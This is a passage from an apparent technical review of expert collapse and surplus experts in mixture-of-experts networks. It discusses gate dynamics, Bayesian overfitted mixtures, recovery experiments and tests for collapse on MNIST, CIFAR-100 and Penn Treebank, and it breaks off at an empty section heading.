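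With the squared error, Varre and colleagues found only partial concentration, because the error can reach zero and the gate then stops moving. The logistic loss keeps falling as the output grows and never reaches its minimum, so the pushes on the gate add up without limit. Their total grows only as the logarithm of time, though, so the decline guaranteed by the proof is very slow. In the experiments, squared-error problems that took longer to solve also produced stronger concentration. When the researchers replaced the softmax with separate sigmoid functions, which let each weight change without affecting the others, they no longer saw the effect.

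These results help explain why the vowel mixtures ended with silent experts even though their outputs could learn. Straight boundaries could not fully separate the overlapping vowels, so the errors never disappeared. A well-placed expert continued to do better on its pair of vowels than a badly placed one, and gradient descent kept pushing the gate in the same direction. The theorem with positive final weights requires experts that can match the target exactly, which the vowel experts could not do.

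### How long a silent expert takes to return

Because the update to an expert's score shrinks with the expert's weight, an expert with little weight is also slow to regain it. If an expert's weight has fallen to a small value $\varepsilon$ and the data then change so that it becomes the better of two experts, its score at first rises only at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues show that the time it needs to regain a given weight grows as $1/\varepsilon$. With a constant advantage of 1, going from 0.0001 back to 0.25 takes about 5,000 units of time. The same recovery would take about 8 units if the update contained the factor $J$ once instead of twice, and half a unit without this factor. Recovery is slow mainly because softmax is combined with plain gradient descent, and much less because the expert performs poorly.

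With more than two experts, a faster way back exists. For an expert with weight $x$, they obtain

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)^2\big[\Lambda+x(1+\|w\|^2)\Delta\big].$$

Here $w$ gives each of the other experts' shares of the remaining weight. The advantage $\Delta$ measures how much better the silent expert is than the weighted average of the others. The term $\Lambda$ is positive when the experts with the most weight tend to be the ones the gate should turn down.

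Suppose A has 90 percent of the remaining weight and B has 10 percent, and A has become the worse of the two. The gate then lowers A's score considerably. A silent expert C gains weight from A's fall even if its own score hardly moves and it is no better than the average of the others. As long as $\Lambda$ stays clearly positive, the recovery time grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If C can gain weight only through its own advantage, the time grows as $1/\varepsilon$ again. More generally, if the bracket shrinks like $x^{\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$, the time grows as $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$. Xu and colleagues built artificial cases with these properties and solved them numerically, and the results agreed with the formulas. How the bracket behaves in a real language model is still unknown.

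### Recovery in trained networks

They also looked for recovery in an actual language model with six layers, eight experts per layer and two active experts per token, trained on news articles without load balancing. After 29,950 steps, they chose one expert in each of the four middle layers, held its weight down for 1,024 steps, and set its average weight to a chosen low value. Then they let training continue for another 1,024 steps. They counted an expert as recovered if its average weight was at least 5 percent at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart.

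In a second version of each run, they weakened the training signal. For one category of news, they replaced the gate gradients of the suppressed expert and a heavily used competing expert with their average, so this category no longer trained the gate to distinguish between them. The two versions were otherwise identical at the start. The table gives the fraction of cases that recovered, over 16 pairs of runs.

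| Average weight at release | Recovered, normal training | Recovered, weakened signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 23.4% | 17.2% |
| 2% | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| 4% | 85.9% | 81.3% |

Experts that started lower recovered less often, as the theory predicts, but partly because they had further to go to reach 5 percent. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales the gradients, so these runs don't test the $1/\varepsilon$ law. Weakening the signal about which expert suits which kind of text delayed recovery by 44 steps on average. Recovery in normal training took 796 steps on average, counting runs that had not recovered as 1,024. In eight further pairs, where each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, the delay was 59 steps. The signal therefore helps an expert return, but most of the recovery time must depend on other things.

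The suppressed experts had all been in regular use before, with an average weight of at least 5 percent. The runs show that a useful expert can recover without load balancing after someone has suppressed it. They provide little evidence about an expert that training itself has turned down, which may never have learned anything useful.

*E = T · H/(O+B)* (Zhang, 2026) reports a larger recovery in a network with 16 experts that learned to sort pictures into 200 classes. Twelve experts counted as dead after 10 epochs, seven after 50 and four after 80. In a related run, the share of routing that went to a group of four experts fell from 14.8 percent to 0.9 percent by epoch 30, then rose to 9.1 percent by epoch 99.

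An expert counts as "dead" here if it is used for less than 1 percent of the test images, so a dead expert may still be used for a few. The count of twelve comes from a 15-epoch warm-up phase, when training routed images at random, so those experts were probably still learning. The later fall from eight dead experts at epoch 20 to four at epoch 80 is better evidence of recovery.

But Zhang credits the recovery to this network's load-balancing penalty, an extra term in the loss that sent images to the dead experts. In a separate test without the penalty, the ordinary training signal did not bring them back, and the count stayed at twelve for 80 epochs. Removing any one of the other mechanisms tested, such as a bonus for uncertain routing, did not prevent the recovery. Doubling the number of experts from 16 to 32 raised the number dead at epoch 40 from seven to 25 and lowered accuracy at that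 point from 33.4 percent to 27.0 percent.

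## Do surplus components empty, duplicate or stay untrained?

Gradient descent lowers the weight of an expert that does worse than the others, but a surplus expert may perform as well as the one it duplicates. Statisticians have long studied this case in a simpler setting, the mixture model, which treats each data point as a draw from one of several components. Each component has its own distribution and a weight that gives its share of the data. Components correspond to experts. The main difference is that a component's weight is the same for every data point, whereas a gate sets new weights for each input.

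### One bell curve fitted with two

Suppose the data come from a single bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A statistician who doesn't know this fits two such curves, with unknown means and an unknown weight $p$:

$$p\,N(\mu_1,1)+(1-p)\,N(\mu_2,1).$$

With one surplus component, the model can reproduce the true distribution in two ways. The surplus component can have zero weight and any mean, or both components can have a mean of 0, with the weight split between them in any way.

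The resulting distributions are identical, so the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data, is identical too. No amount of data can therefore favour an empty component over a duplicate, or the reverse. *Model-based clustering based on sparse finite Gaussian mixtures* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2014) points out that the data provide almost no information about the parameters of a nearly empty component, and that for two nearly identical components the data determine only the sum of the weights. Something other than fit must determine which solution a method reaches.

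### How a prior can settle it

In Bayesian statistics, that something can be the prior. A Bayesian analysis does not pick a single best setting of the parameters. It spreads probability over all settings, in proportion to how well each fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. The result is the posterior distribution, and the prior is the part that describes plausibility beforehand. For the weights of $k$ components, a common choice is the Dirichlet prior, whose density is proportional to

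$$p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\,p_2^{\alpha_2-1}\cdots p_k^{\alpha_k-1}.$$

If every $\alpha_j$ is 1, all combinations of weights are equally plausible. Smaller values favour weights near zero, and larger values favour an even spread.

Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved that the outcome depends on how the $\alpha_j$ compare with $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in each component. Suppose $k_0$ components are enough and the number of data points $n$ grows without limit. If every $\alpha_j$ is below $d/2$, the posterior concentrates on settings where $k-k_0$ components are nearly empty, with a combined weight of at most about $1/\sqrt n$. If every $\alpha_j$ is above $d/2$, two or more components merge instead, and each keeps a non-negligible weight. The paper has no general result for values on both sides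 of $d/2$ or equal to it.

The threshold comes from comparing the prior probabilities of the two solutions. An empty component must have a weight below about $1/\sqrt n$, which has a prior probability of about $n^{-\alpha/2}$, but its $d$ parameters can take any value. A merged component can have any share of the weight, but its $d$ parameters must match those of its twin to within about $n^{-1/4}$, which has a prior probability of about $n^{-d/4}$. The match can be this loose because errors in opposite directions largely cancel as long as the weighted average of the two components is accurate. Emptying is therefore more probable under the prior when $\alpha/2<d/4$, or equivalently $\alpha<d/2$.

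With 10,000 data points and one extra component, and leaving out constant factors, the comparison looks like this:

| Parameters per component, $d$ | Prior value, $\alpha$ | Room for an empty extra | Room for a merged extra | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Merges |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | Empties |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Empties |

A prior usually has little effect when data are unlimited, but here the data are consistent with more than one outcome, so the prior determines which one occurs.

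Rousseau and Mengersen checked the theorem by fitting two components to samples of 100 to 5,000 points from a single Gaussian. With one parameter per component and $\alpha=1$, both means approached the true value as the samples grew, but the weights remained unstable. In a two-dimensional version with more parameters per component, one component was effectively empty. At the threshold, the results varied from sample to sample.

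For real, finite samples, the limit of $d/2$ is too high. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues needed much smaller prior values to empty surplus components. Van Havre, White and colleagues (2015) point out in *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* that extra components otherwise keep some chance of receiving data points.

A vanishing weight also doesn't necessarily mean that a component is unused. With 10,000 data points, a weight of $1/\sqrt n$ is 1 percent, or about 100 points. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, prove that for one common family of priors, the weights of extra components vanish as the sample grows, but the number of components with at least one data point does not converge to the true number. Similarly, an expert with a small routing share is not necessarily dead.

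The theorem doesn't directly apply to neural networks. It assumes that small changes in a component's parameters always change its distribution, which is often false for networks with hidden layers. More importantly, it describes a posterior, which takes into account the volume of parameter space each solution occupies. Gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point and stops where the slope is zero, however small that volume is. So the theorem doesn't show that surplus experts always empty, even though each expert has thousands or millions of parameters, which makes $d/2$ enormous.

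### Where gradient descent stops

The two-curve example is simple enough to follow that path. Let $m=p\mu_1+(1-p)\mu_2$ be the weighted average of the two means and $v=p\mu_1^2+(1-p)\mu_2^2$ the weighted average of their squares. If both means are close to 0 and data are unlimited, the likelihood loss, measured from its lowest possible value, is approximately

$$L\approx \tfrac12 m^2+\tfrac14 v^2.$$

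Suppose the components start with equal weights and means of 0.1 and 0.3, so only the second is far from 0. Training adjusts the means and the softmax scores behind the weights at the same speed. The largest error is in the average $m$, and the quickest way to correct it is to lower both means by about 0.2, to −0.1 and 0.1. The weights hardly change and end up at about 0.51 and 0.49. The two means then move slowly toward 0 together. The surplus component becomes a duplicate, although it started as the worse of the two.

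The creep is very slow because the remaining error depends only on the squares of the means. In steps of size 1, moving the means from ±0.1 to ±0.01 takes roughly 10,000 steps. *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM* (2018) proves a related result for expectation-maximisation (EM) on real samples. EM, a standard method of fitting mixtures, alternates between estimating how likely each component is to have produced each data point and updating the components to match. When the two weights are fixed at one half each, the error in the estimated locations is of order $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ data points, rather than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 points, the error is therefore about 0.1 instead of 0.01. This slowdown disappears when the weights are fixed but unequal. Duplicates thus slow learning even when they do not harm the final fit.

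Much of the theory fixes the weights, which also rules out emptying from the start, since a component with a fixed positive weight can't empty. *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression* (2025), a study of mixtures of two linear models, notes that earlier work had concentrated on known weights and that the behaviour of EM with surplus components and unknown weights was not fully understood.

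### Surplus experts that cannot shrink

Proofs about mixtures of experts are harder still because the gate and the experts change together during training. In *Guided by the Experts*, Liao and Kyrillidis (2025) made the problem manageable by training a student mixture to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher mixture, which are correct by definition. The student has the same form as the teacher but more experts, so the number of surplus experts is known. In the experiment, the teacher had 5 experts, the student had 25, and each input contained 1,000 numbers.

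The student's output is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \operatorname{sigmoid}(\bar v_i\cdot x)\;\sigma(\bar w_i\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(a)=a^3-3a.$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the input direction that expert $i$ responds to, and $\bar v_i$ is the direction its gate uses. The bars mean that the model scales each vector to length 1, so only its direction can change. Each gate weight is a separate sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss is the squared error of the summed output, which corresponds to the blended error among the three from 1991.

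Each of the teacher's experts ended up with exactly one counterpart in the student. The reason lies in how alignment grows. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a student expert's direction and a teacher expert's direction, so that 1 means they agree and 0 means they are at right angles. Early in training, $c$ grows at a rate proportional to $c^2$. In suitable units of time,

$$c(t)=\frac{1}{1/c(0)-t}.$$

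Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. If two student experts start with cosines of 0.06 and 0.04 to the same teacher expert, the first reaches 0.5 at time 14.7, when the second has reached only about 0.10. Once the first has matched the teacher expert, it supplies that part of the answer, and the second is no longer pulled toward it. The gates follow the experts, because a gate's alignment grows at a rate proportional to the cube of its expert's alignment.

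This competition prevents duplicates, but the unmatched experts, still close to random, contribute to every answer. Liao and Kyrillidis prove that, for a limited period after the last match, these experts stay nearly at right angles to the teacher's experts and to one another. Neither an expert nor its gate can shrink, because the model rescales both vectors to unit length. On standard Gaussian inputs, the gate weight of every expert, matched or not, averages one half.

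According to the formulas in the proof, each unmatched expert adds about 1.8 to the mean squared error for inputs of this kind, so 20 of them add about 35. The mean square of the teacher's total output is about 8.8, so a model that always answered zero would do better than this student. More training might reduce the error. For example, two surplus experts could cancel each other by turning in opposite directions while their gates agree, but the theorem does not cover that late stage of training.

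Liao and Kyrillidis instead prune the student greedily, repeatedly deleting the expert whose removal lowers the error most until no deletion lowers it further. They prove that this procedure removes all the surplus experts and none of the matched ones if it runs during the period their first theorem covers. If the pruned student starts close enough to the teacher, further training brings the remaining error to zero exponentially fast.

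The study is therefore a clear case of surplus experts staying untrained and needing a separate removal step. It is weak evidence about ordinary mixtures, though, because its design excluded experts with an adjustable output size and gates with an adjustable constant. Either could have reduced the harm by shrinking the surplus experts' contribution.

### Surplus experts with free weights

Experts can fade in the mixtures that Candocia and colleagues study. Their artificial data come from $m$ sources. For each example, they choose a source $\ell$ at random, draw the input $x$ from a round Gaussian cluster centred at $\mu_\ell$, and set the answer to a linear function of $x$ plus noise, $y=\theta_\ell\cdot x+\text{noise}$. The fitted model has the same structure with $K$ experts. Expert $i$ has a centre $\mu_i$, a linear rule $\theta_i$ and a mixing weight $\pi_i$, which is its overall share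 of the data.

This is a mixture of experts with a softmax gate. For a new input, the model's average prediction is a weighted sum of the experts' predictions, with gate scores

$$s_i(x)=\mu_i\cdot x+\log\pi_i-\tfrac12\|\mu_i\|^2.$$

The mixing weight enters as a constant added to the score, so lowering it far enough can silence an expert.

Candocia and colleagues train the model with gradient EM. In each round, the algorithm calculates every expert's responsibility for every example, as with the 1991 likelihood error, then moves the centres and linear rules by one gradient step. They show that this update is the same as a gradient step on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

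The algorithm updates the mixing weights by a different rule. With the centres and linear rules fixed, finding the best weights is a convex problem, which has no false minima, and the proof assumes that the algorithm solves it almost exactly in every round. This can change the outcome in the earlier example, where the component means start at 0.1 and 0.3 and the true mean is 0. The best fit gives all the weight to the component at 0.1. If the algorithm sets the weights to this optimum before it moves the means, the component at 0.3 gets no weight and therefore no gradient, and the component at 0.1 moves to 0 alone. From the same start, gradient descent on all the parameters together produced two duplicates.

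Even solving exactly for the weights doesn't always empty a surplus component. If the two means start at 0.1 and −0.3, on opposite sides of the true value, the best weights are about 0.76 and 0.24, so both components remain in use, at least at first.

In the experiments, the algorithm approximated the best weights with four quick updates per round. Each update replaces an expert's weight with its average responsibility. If an expert consistently underperforms, each update multiplies its weight by a factor below one. At a constant factor of 0.9, a weight of 0.1 would drop to 0.0001 in about 66 updates. In the softmax example of the previous section, plain gradient descent needed more than 16,000 steps for the same drop.

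### How many experts stayed in use

To see what happened to surplus experts, Candocia and colleagues fitted 16 experts to data from six sources, with 10,000 training examples and 20 runs per setting. They compared free mixing weights with versions that added a load-balancing penalty. They counted a run as successful if its KL divergence on new data was at most 0.02 at each of the last three checks.

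| | Sources equally common | Sources unequally common |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of true experts | 6 | 3.79 |
| Effective number in the fitted model, free weights | 6.09 | 3.82 |
| Effective number, mild balancing (strength 0.1) | about 7.0 | about 5.4 |
| Successful runs, free weights | 100% | 85% |
| Successful runs, strong balancing (strength 0.4 or more) | 25–45% | 25–45% |

The result for equally common sources is good evidence that surplus experts emptied. Every run succeeded, so each of the six clusters must have had at least one expert, and an average effective number of 6.09 means there can have been few duplicates. There may still have been some, because splitting one cluster evenly between two experts would raise the effective number to about 6.5, and the average would fit with such a split in about one run in six.

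The data with unequal sources are less informative. The rarest source produces one example in a million, so the training set is expected to contain only 0.01 examples from it. The network had practically no chance to learn this source, and adding an expert for it would hardly change the effective number.

After training, Candocia and colleagues also deleted all but the experts with the largest mixing weights. They rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one and did no further training. Models with free weights were about as accurate with six experts as with all 16, but models trained with strong balancing needed nearly all of their experts. The balancing penalty had spread the work over experts that the task did not require, and in many runs it had also prevented a good fit.

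These experiments come closest to what the 1991 paper described, since a mixture with more experts than it needs concentrates its routing on about the right number without a removal step. The proof guarantees that the loss becomes small, but not that routing concentrates in this way. Progress in the proof means that experts move closer to the true expert of their cluster, and if every expert reached it, the surplus experts would all be duplicates. Candocia and colleagues list as an open question whether the effective number of experts provably ends up near the true number.

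The theorem also departs from practice by assuming unlimited data, linear experts and clusters that lie very far apart, and by starting each linear rule from a fit to nearby data. The experiments relax some of these conditions. They use finite samples, for example, and experts that started from random linear rules succeeded almost as often. But all the experiments train the mixing weights by the special rule, so they don't show whether a standard gate trained by gradient descent would concentrate its routing similarly.

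### Why the search needs more experts than the solution

The extra experts helped training by giving it a better starting point. When a mixture has exactly as many experts as there are clusters, a random start will often put two experts in one cluster and none in another. One expert then has to cover two clusters, which it does badly. *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis* (2025) calls these mismatches "many-fit-one", where several components share a cluster, and "one-fit-many", where one component is stretched over several clusters. Components that share a cluster can still describe it perfectly, but a stretched component usually can't describe all of its clusters well.

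Training often fails to move an expert from a crowded cluster to a cluster that has none. To move, the expert must receive some gradient from the distant data, but its responsibility for those data falls exponentially with the squared distance, so it receives almost none when the clusters are well separated. When Candocia and colleagues fitted eight experts to six clusters, fits were less successful with centres 12 standard deviations apart than with centres two apart, even though distant clusters are easier to tell apart. When the clusters were closer, an expert could still move to a cluster without one.

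Candocia and colleagues place the starting centres at random data points, so the number of experts needed to cover every cluster follows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every item of a set. With $m$ equally common clusters and $K$ starting centres, the probability of missing a given cluster is $(1-1/m)^K$, which is less than $e^{-K/m}$. The probability of missing at least one is therefore below $m\,e^{-K/m}$. To keep this below a chosen failure rate $\delta$, it is enough to have

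$$K\ge m\log\frac{m}{\delta}.$$

For ten clusters and a failure rate of 5 percent, this gives 53 experts, ignoring the theorem's constant factor. Ten experts would have only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of starting with one in every cluster. With 53, each cluster gets about five on average, so more than 40 are surplus from the beginning, and they are needed only because nobody can tell beforehand which ten will be enough.

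The theorem shows only that this many experts are sufficient. But in experiments with up to 50 clusters and 100 experts, the boundary between failure and success was sharp, which suggests that with random starting centres that many are also necessary. Liao and Kyrillidis require a similar number for a related reason, since their student needs at least one expert that starts well enough aligned with each of the teacher's experts.

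The advice is older than these proofs. *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis* traces it to Dasgupta and Schulman, who in 2000 recommended starting with about $\log(m)/w_{\min}$ clusters, where $w_{\min}$ is the weight of the smallest true cluster. If all $m$ true clusters are equally common, this is again $m\log m$. Estimating extra parameters can help even without extra components. Numerical results in *Benefits of over-parameterization with EM* (2018) show advantages for a version of EM that estimates the mixture weights over one that is given the true weights.

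The number of experts needed grows quickly if some clusters are rare. If the rarest of ten clusters supplies 1 percent of the data, the same calculation gives about 530 experts, ten times as many as for equal clusters. This figure depends on choosing the starting centres independently at random, so a method that deliberately spread them out might need fewer experts.

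## Are the ignored experts the unneeded ones?

A gate compares experts as they are at one moment in training. Whether the task needs an expert depends on what that expert could have learned, which the gate's gradient does not measure.

Suppose two experts can each produce one straight line, for inputs $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. Expert A has trained well, and expert B is stuck at a constant output of 5. If the correct output is $x$, A fits it exactly and B is not needed. If the correct output is $|x|$, which is V-shaped, A's best fit is a constant 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.083. Two lines, one for each arm of the V, would bring the error to zero. On both tasks B is worse than A for every input, so gradient descent reduces B's weight, and deleting B afterwards changes nothing. But on the second task the model still lacks a second line, which B could have provided with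 training.

*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) illustrates collapse with a similar one-dimensional example. The feedback loop between gate and experts keeps the model stuck in a local optimum, where no small change would improve it but a large one would.

### The test for collapse

To find out which case applies, a researcher can train a second model with the same experts and the same kind of gate, but make it use the experts that the first model ignored. The researcher could do this by penalizing uneven use, fixing the gate in advance to a sensible split, or changing the training schedule. If the second model reaches a lower loss, the first model had collapsed.

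If the second model does no better, the result is harder to interpret, because the silent experts may be surplus or the method of forcing them into use may have done damage. A balancing penalty becomes part of what training minimises, so it can pull the gate away from the best split. Strong balancing made good fits much rarer on the artificial data of Candocia and colleagues, where most of the experts were surplus. A penalty could do similar damage in a model that needed all its experts, and the comparison alone could not distinguish that damage from a surplus of experts.

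The result also depends on whether the researcher compares training loss or test loss. A model that spreads its inputs over more experts can fit the training data better and still do worse on new data, because each expert learns from fewer examples. Many studies report only test error, which mixes the two effects.

### Five experts for ten digits

Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, tested this directly with small image classifiers. The first task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. They chose five experts so that each could take two of the ten digits, and trained them together with a gate on 10,000 images. On 2,000 test images, the trained gate used only three of the five experts.

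A second task mixed six digits with six kinds of clothing from FashionMNIST, a similar collection, and the network had six experts. One expert handled both digits and clothes, although the researchers had expected the gate to separate them because they look very different.

To test whether these odd divisions were still good ones, they prepared a better gate. They first trained each of the five experts on just two digits: 0 and 7, 1 and 9, 2 and 4, 3 and 8, or 5 and 6. They then froze these experts and trained a gate with them. The gate learned to send each digit to the right expert. Next, they froze this gate, discarded the experts and trained five new ones with it. For comparison, they also trained new experts with the frozen gate from the original joint training. The table gives averages over five runs.

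| Task | Where the frozen gate came from | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 experts | Joint training | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Digits, 5 experts | Experts taught one pair each | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Digits and clothes, 6 experts | Joint training | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Digits and clothes, 6 experts | Experts taught one pair each | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Overfitting can't explain the difference on the digits, because the taught gate cut the training loss to about a quarter. Both gates had the same form, so joint training could in principle have found the better split. By the test above, the original model had collapsed, and at least some of the experts it ignored would have been useful.

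However, the two gates differ in more than the number of experts they use. The taught gate also divides the digits more cleanly, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not try a clean split among three experts, which would have separated the effect of the cleaner division from that of the number of experts. The taught gate does much of the classification itself. Once it has narrowed ten digits down to two, the expert only has to choose between them. This greatly helps experts this small, which pass every image through a layer of five units, while the gate's corresponding layer has 128. Three larger experts might have been enough.

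The tendency to ignore experts was not very stable either. When the researchers trained the same design on all 60,000 images, the run with the lowest training error used nearly all five experts. Six times as much data presumably did not create a need for two more experts, so the three-expert solution looks like an accident of training rather than a sign of how many experts the task needs.

### Twenty experts for a hundred classes

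The main experiments compared plain training to training with either of two penalties. The importance penalty, which Shazeer and colleagues had proposed, is based on the total gate weight that each expert receives over a batch of images. It is proportional to the standard deviation of these totals divided by their mean, so it is zero only if all experts receive the same total. The similarity penalty of Krishnamurthy and colleagues depends instead on how much the images that share an expert differ.

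They measured use by the entropy of the average gate weights, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, in bits. The quantity $2^H$ is the number of equally used experts that would have the same entropy. It is similar to the effective number defined earlier but gives more weight to rarely used experts. CIFAR-100, the hardest of the tasks, consists of small photographs in 100 classes, and the mixture used for it had 20 experts. For each method, the table shows the run with the lowest training error and the standard deviation of the test error over all runs.

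| Task and training method | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally used experts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 experts, plain | 2.17 | 4.5 | 0.038 ± 0.009 |
| Digits, importance penalty | 2.32 | 5.0 | 0.032 ± 0.008 |
| Digits, similarity penalty | 2.25 | 4.7 | 0.029 ± 0.009 |
| Clothes, 5 experts, plain | 2.05 | 4.1 | 0.104 ± 0.006 |
| Clothes, importance penalty | 2.32 | 5.0 | 0.103 ± 0.006 |
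| CIFAR-100, 20 experts, plain | 1.02 | 2.0 | 0.460 ± 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100, importance penalty | 3.98 | 15.8 | 0.483 ± 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100, similarity penalty | 1.28 | 2.4 | 0.457 ± 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100, attentive gate | 2.18 | 4.5 | 0.450 ± 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100, attentive gate and importance penalty | 4.14 | 17.6 | 0.447 ± 0.005 |

On CIFAR-100, the plain model had 20 experts but concentrated its routing as if it had two. It still made fewer errors than the model that the importance penalty had pushed to use almost 16. A single network the size of one expert had an error of 0.575, so using more than one expert did help. But these results don't suggest that ignoring most of its experts made the plain model less accurate.

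The last two rows show results for an attentive gate, which scores each expert by how well the gate's internal representation of the image matches the expert's own. The gate therefore takes account of what each expert computes, but every expert must run before it can choose. This gate had the lowest error in the table when it used the experts nearly evenly. Yet adding the penalty lowered its error by only 0.003, less than the variation between runs, although it roughly quadrupled the number of experts in use. The improvement over the plain model therefore probably came from the gate. Even use hurt with the other kind of gate but made no clear difference with this one, so the task alone can't explain the harm.

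Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not give training losses for CIFAR-100. With 50,000 training images and 20 evenly used experts, each expert gets about 2,500 images, or 25 per class if the classes are mixed. Training each expert on so few images may explain the evenly used model's higher test error, and its training loss may even have been lower than the plain model's. In that case the plain model would have collapsed in the strict sense and still been the better classifier.

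The emotion-recognition model in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* had even less data, with 3,838 training examples for seven experts. The change that brought more experts into use raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −4.7 to +7.3), so the silent experts could be useless or worth several points. Among the three concentrated runs whose routing the researchers could examine, the most concentrated was also the most accurate, but accuracy varied by 13 points between random starts of the same model. A test for collapse with only a few runs per version can easily miss a real effect of several points.

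Some balancing may also improve accuracy where fully equal use brings no further gain. *LiME* (2026) tested layers with four experts on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy was highest with a moderate balancing penalty, which *LiME* attributes to somewhat uneven use. But use was already almost perfectly even at a fifth of that penalty strength, so the penalty may have helped in some other way. Even without balancing, the entropy was equivalent to about 3.1 equally used experts, a milder imbalance than in the CIFAR-100 model.

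### More experts than classes

Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the number of experts for the ten digits from five to ten and then to 15 to see whether the penalties could adapt to a surplus. The gate used all 15 experts with the importance penalty but fewer with the similarity penalty. They interpret the latter result as the gate using only as many experts as the task requires.

This part of the study is closest to the 1991 claim, because five experts already classified digits well and most of the 15 were very likely surplus. But the researchers report no error rates for these runs, so we can't tell whether the smaller set was enough. They also don't report a run with 15 experts and no penalty, which would have shown what ordinary training does with surplus experts.

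The formula for the similarity penalty gives a further reason for doubt. Take two images whose squared distance is $q$, and suppose the gate sends each image to a single one of $M$ experts. The pair's contribution to the penalty is

$$+\frac{\beta_s\,q}{M}\ \text{ with the same expert},\qquad -\frac{\beta_d\,q}{M(M-1)}\ \text{ with different experts},$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_d$ are positive numbers that the designer sets. The penalty is always lower if the two images go to different experts, however similar they are. It too pushes toward using more experts, just very gently for similar images. Going from five experts to 15 also makes the first term three times weaker and the second about ten times weaker. So the number of experts left in use depends on the designer's settings as well as on the digits.

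### The same network with and without collapse

Adding a penalty changes what training minimises, which makes the comparison less clear. In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) changed the training schedule instead. Their layers contain several experts, which they call modules, and a gate that picks a fixed number of them for each input. For every training example, the algorithm stores the best choice of experts found so far, starting from a random one. Occasionally it samples alternatives from the gate and replaces the stored choice if one of them fits the example better. Between these checks, it trains the experts and the gate on the stored choices.

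The network avoided collapse only if the algorithm took enough gradient steps between reassignments. Presumably this works because every expert starts with a random share of the examples and has time to learn from them before the gate can reassign them. Kirsch and colleagues report that collapsed models ended with a lower likelihood than models that did not collapse. Since the network and the objective were the same, this comparison is close to an ideal form of the test, and it shows that the ignored experts would have been useful. However, they give no figures for this result.

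Their results for predicting words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 0.9 million words of English text, show how much the training method matters. They compared their algorithm with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that treats the gate's choice as an action and rewards it based on how well the network predicts. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on test data after 50,000 steps.

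| Training method | Experts active per word | 5 experts available | 15 experts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | 1 | 236.8 | 229.7 |
| Kirsch and colleagues | 3 | 236.3 | 246.5 |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 240.5 | 240.8 |
| REINFORCE | 3 | 267.6 | 274.1 |

The ten additional experts helped only in the first row. This suggests that at least some of them were not surplus, though someone who had trained only with REINFORCE would have concluded that they were. The evidence is modest because the improvement is about 3 percent and Kirsch and colleagues do not report variation between runs. Still, the example illustrates why the definition of a surplus expert refers to a model that is "trained well".

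In a separate artificial task, the data came from two sources and the network had two experts. Each expert learned one source, and the loss fell to zero. Because that task had no surplus experts, it can't show what the algorithm does with unneeded ones. In the language task, the network ended up using all its experts, but the number it needed is unknown.

### Tasks with known rules

With artificial tasks, researchers can know the right division of labour in advance. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) used tasks with several rules and labelled each example with the rule that determined its answer. In the simplest tasks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two inputs. They trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, always with one expert per rule.

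They measured collapse and specialisation separately. With $R$ equally common rules and $p(m)$ as the routing share of expert $m$, one of their collapse measures is

$$C_{\text{worst}}=1-R\,\min_m p(m).$$

The collapse measure is 0 if all experts get equal shares and 1 if any expert gets nothing. One of the specialisation measures is based on mutual information, which here means how much the choice of expert reveals about the rule. It is 0 if each rule has its own expert and 1 if the choice reveals nothing. A gate that picks experts at random therefore gets the best possible score for collapse and the worst for specialisation.

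The central comparison was between models that learned their own gate and models with a gate fixed to the correct rule. The fixed-gate models performed best in most experiments, especially with many rules. Models with a learned gate collapsed, and more so as the number of rules increased. The collapse was milder when the gate received only the rule label and not the other inputs, which could interfere with its routing.

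This is stronger evidence than the digit experiment for two reasons. The models trained on new data at every step, so they could not overfit a fixed training set. Mittal and colleagues also show that, with enough capacity, a learned gate can represent everything the fixed gate can, so the remaining gap comes from training. But as in the digit experiment, the better model both used all its experts and assigned them correctly, and the study does not separate the effects of the two.

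With one expert per rule, a perfect division uses every expert, so if one is unused, another has to cover at least two rules. This may not always have raised the loss. With only a few rules, one undivided network often did as well as the mixtures, so a single expert could perhaps have covered two rules equally well. Mittal and colleagues left the case of more experts than rules to future work.

### Collapse under adversarial training

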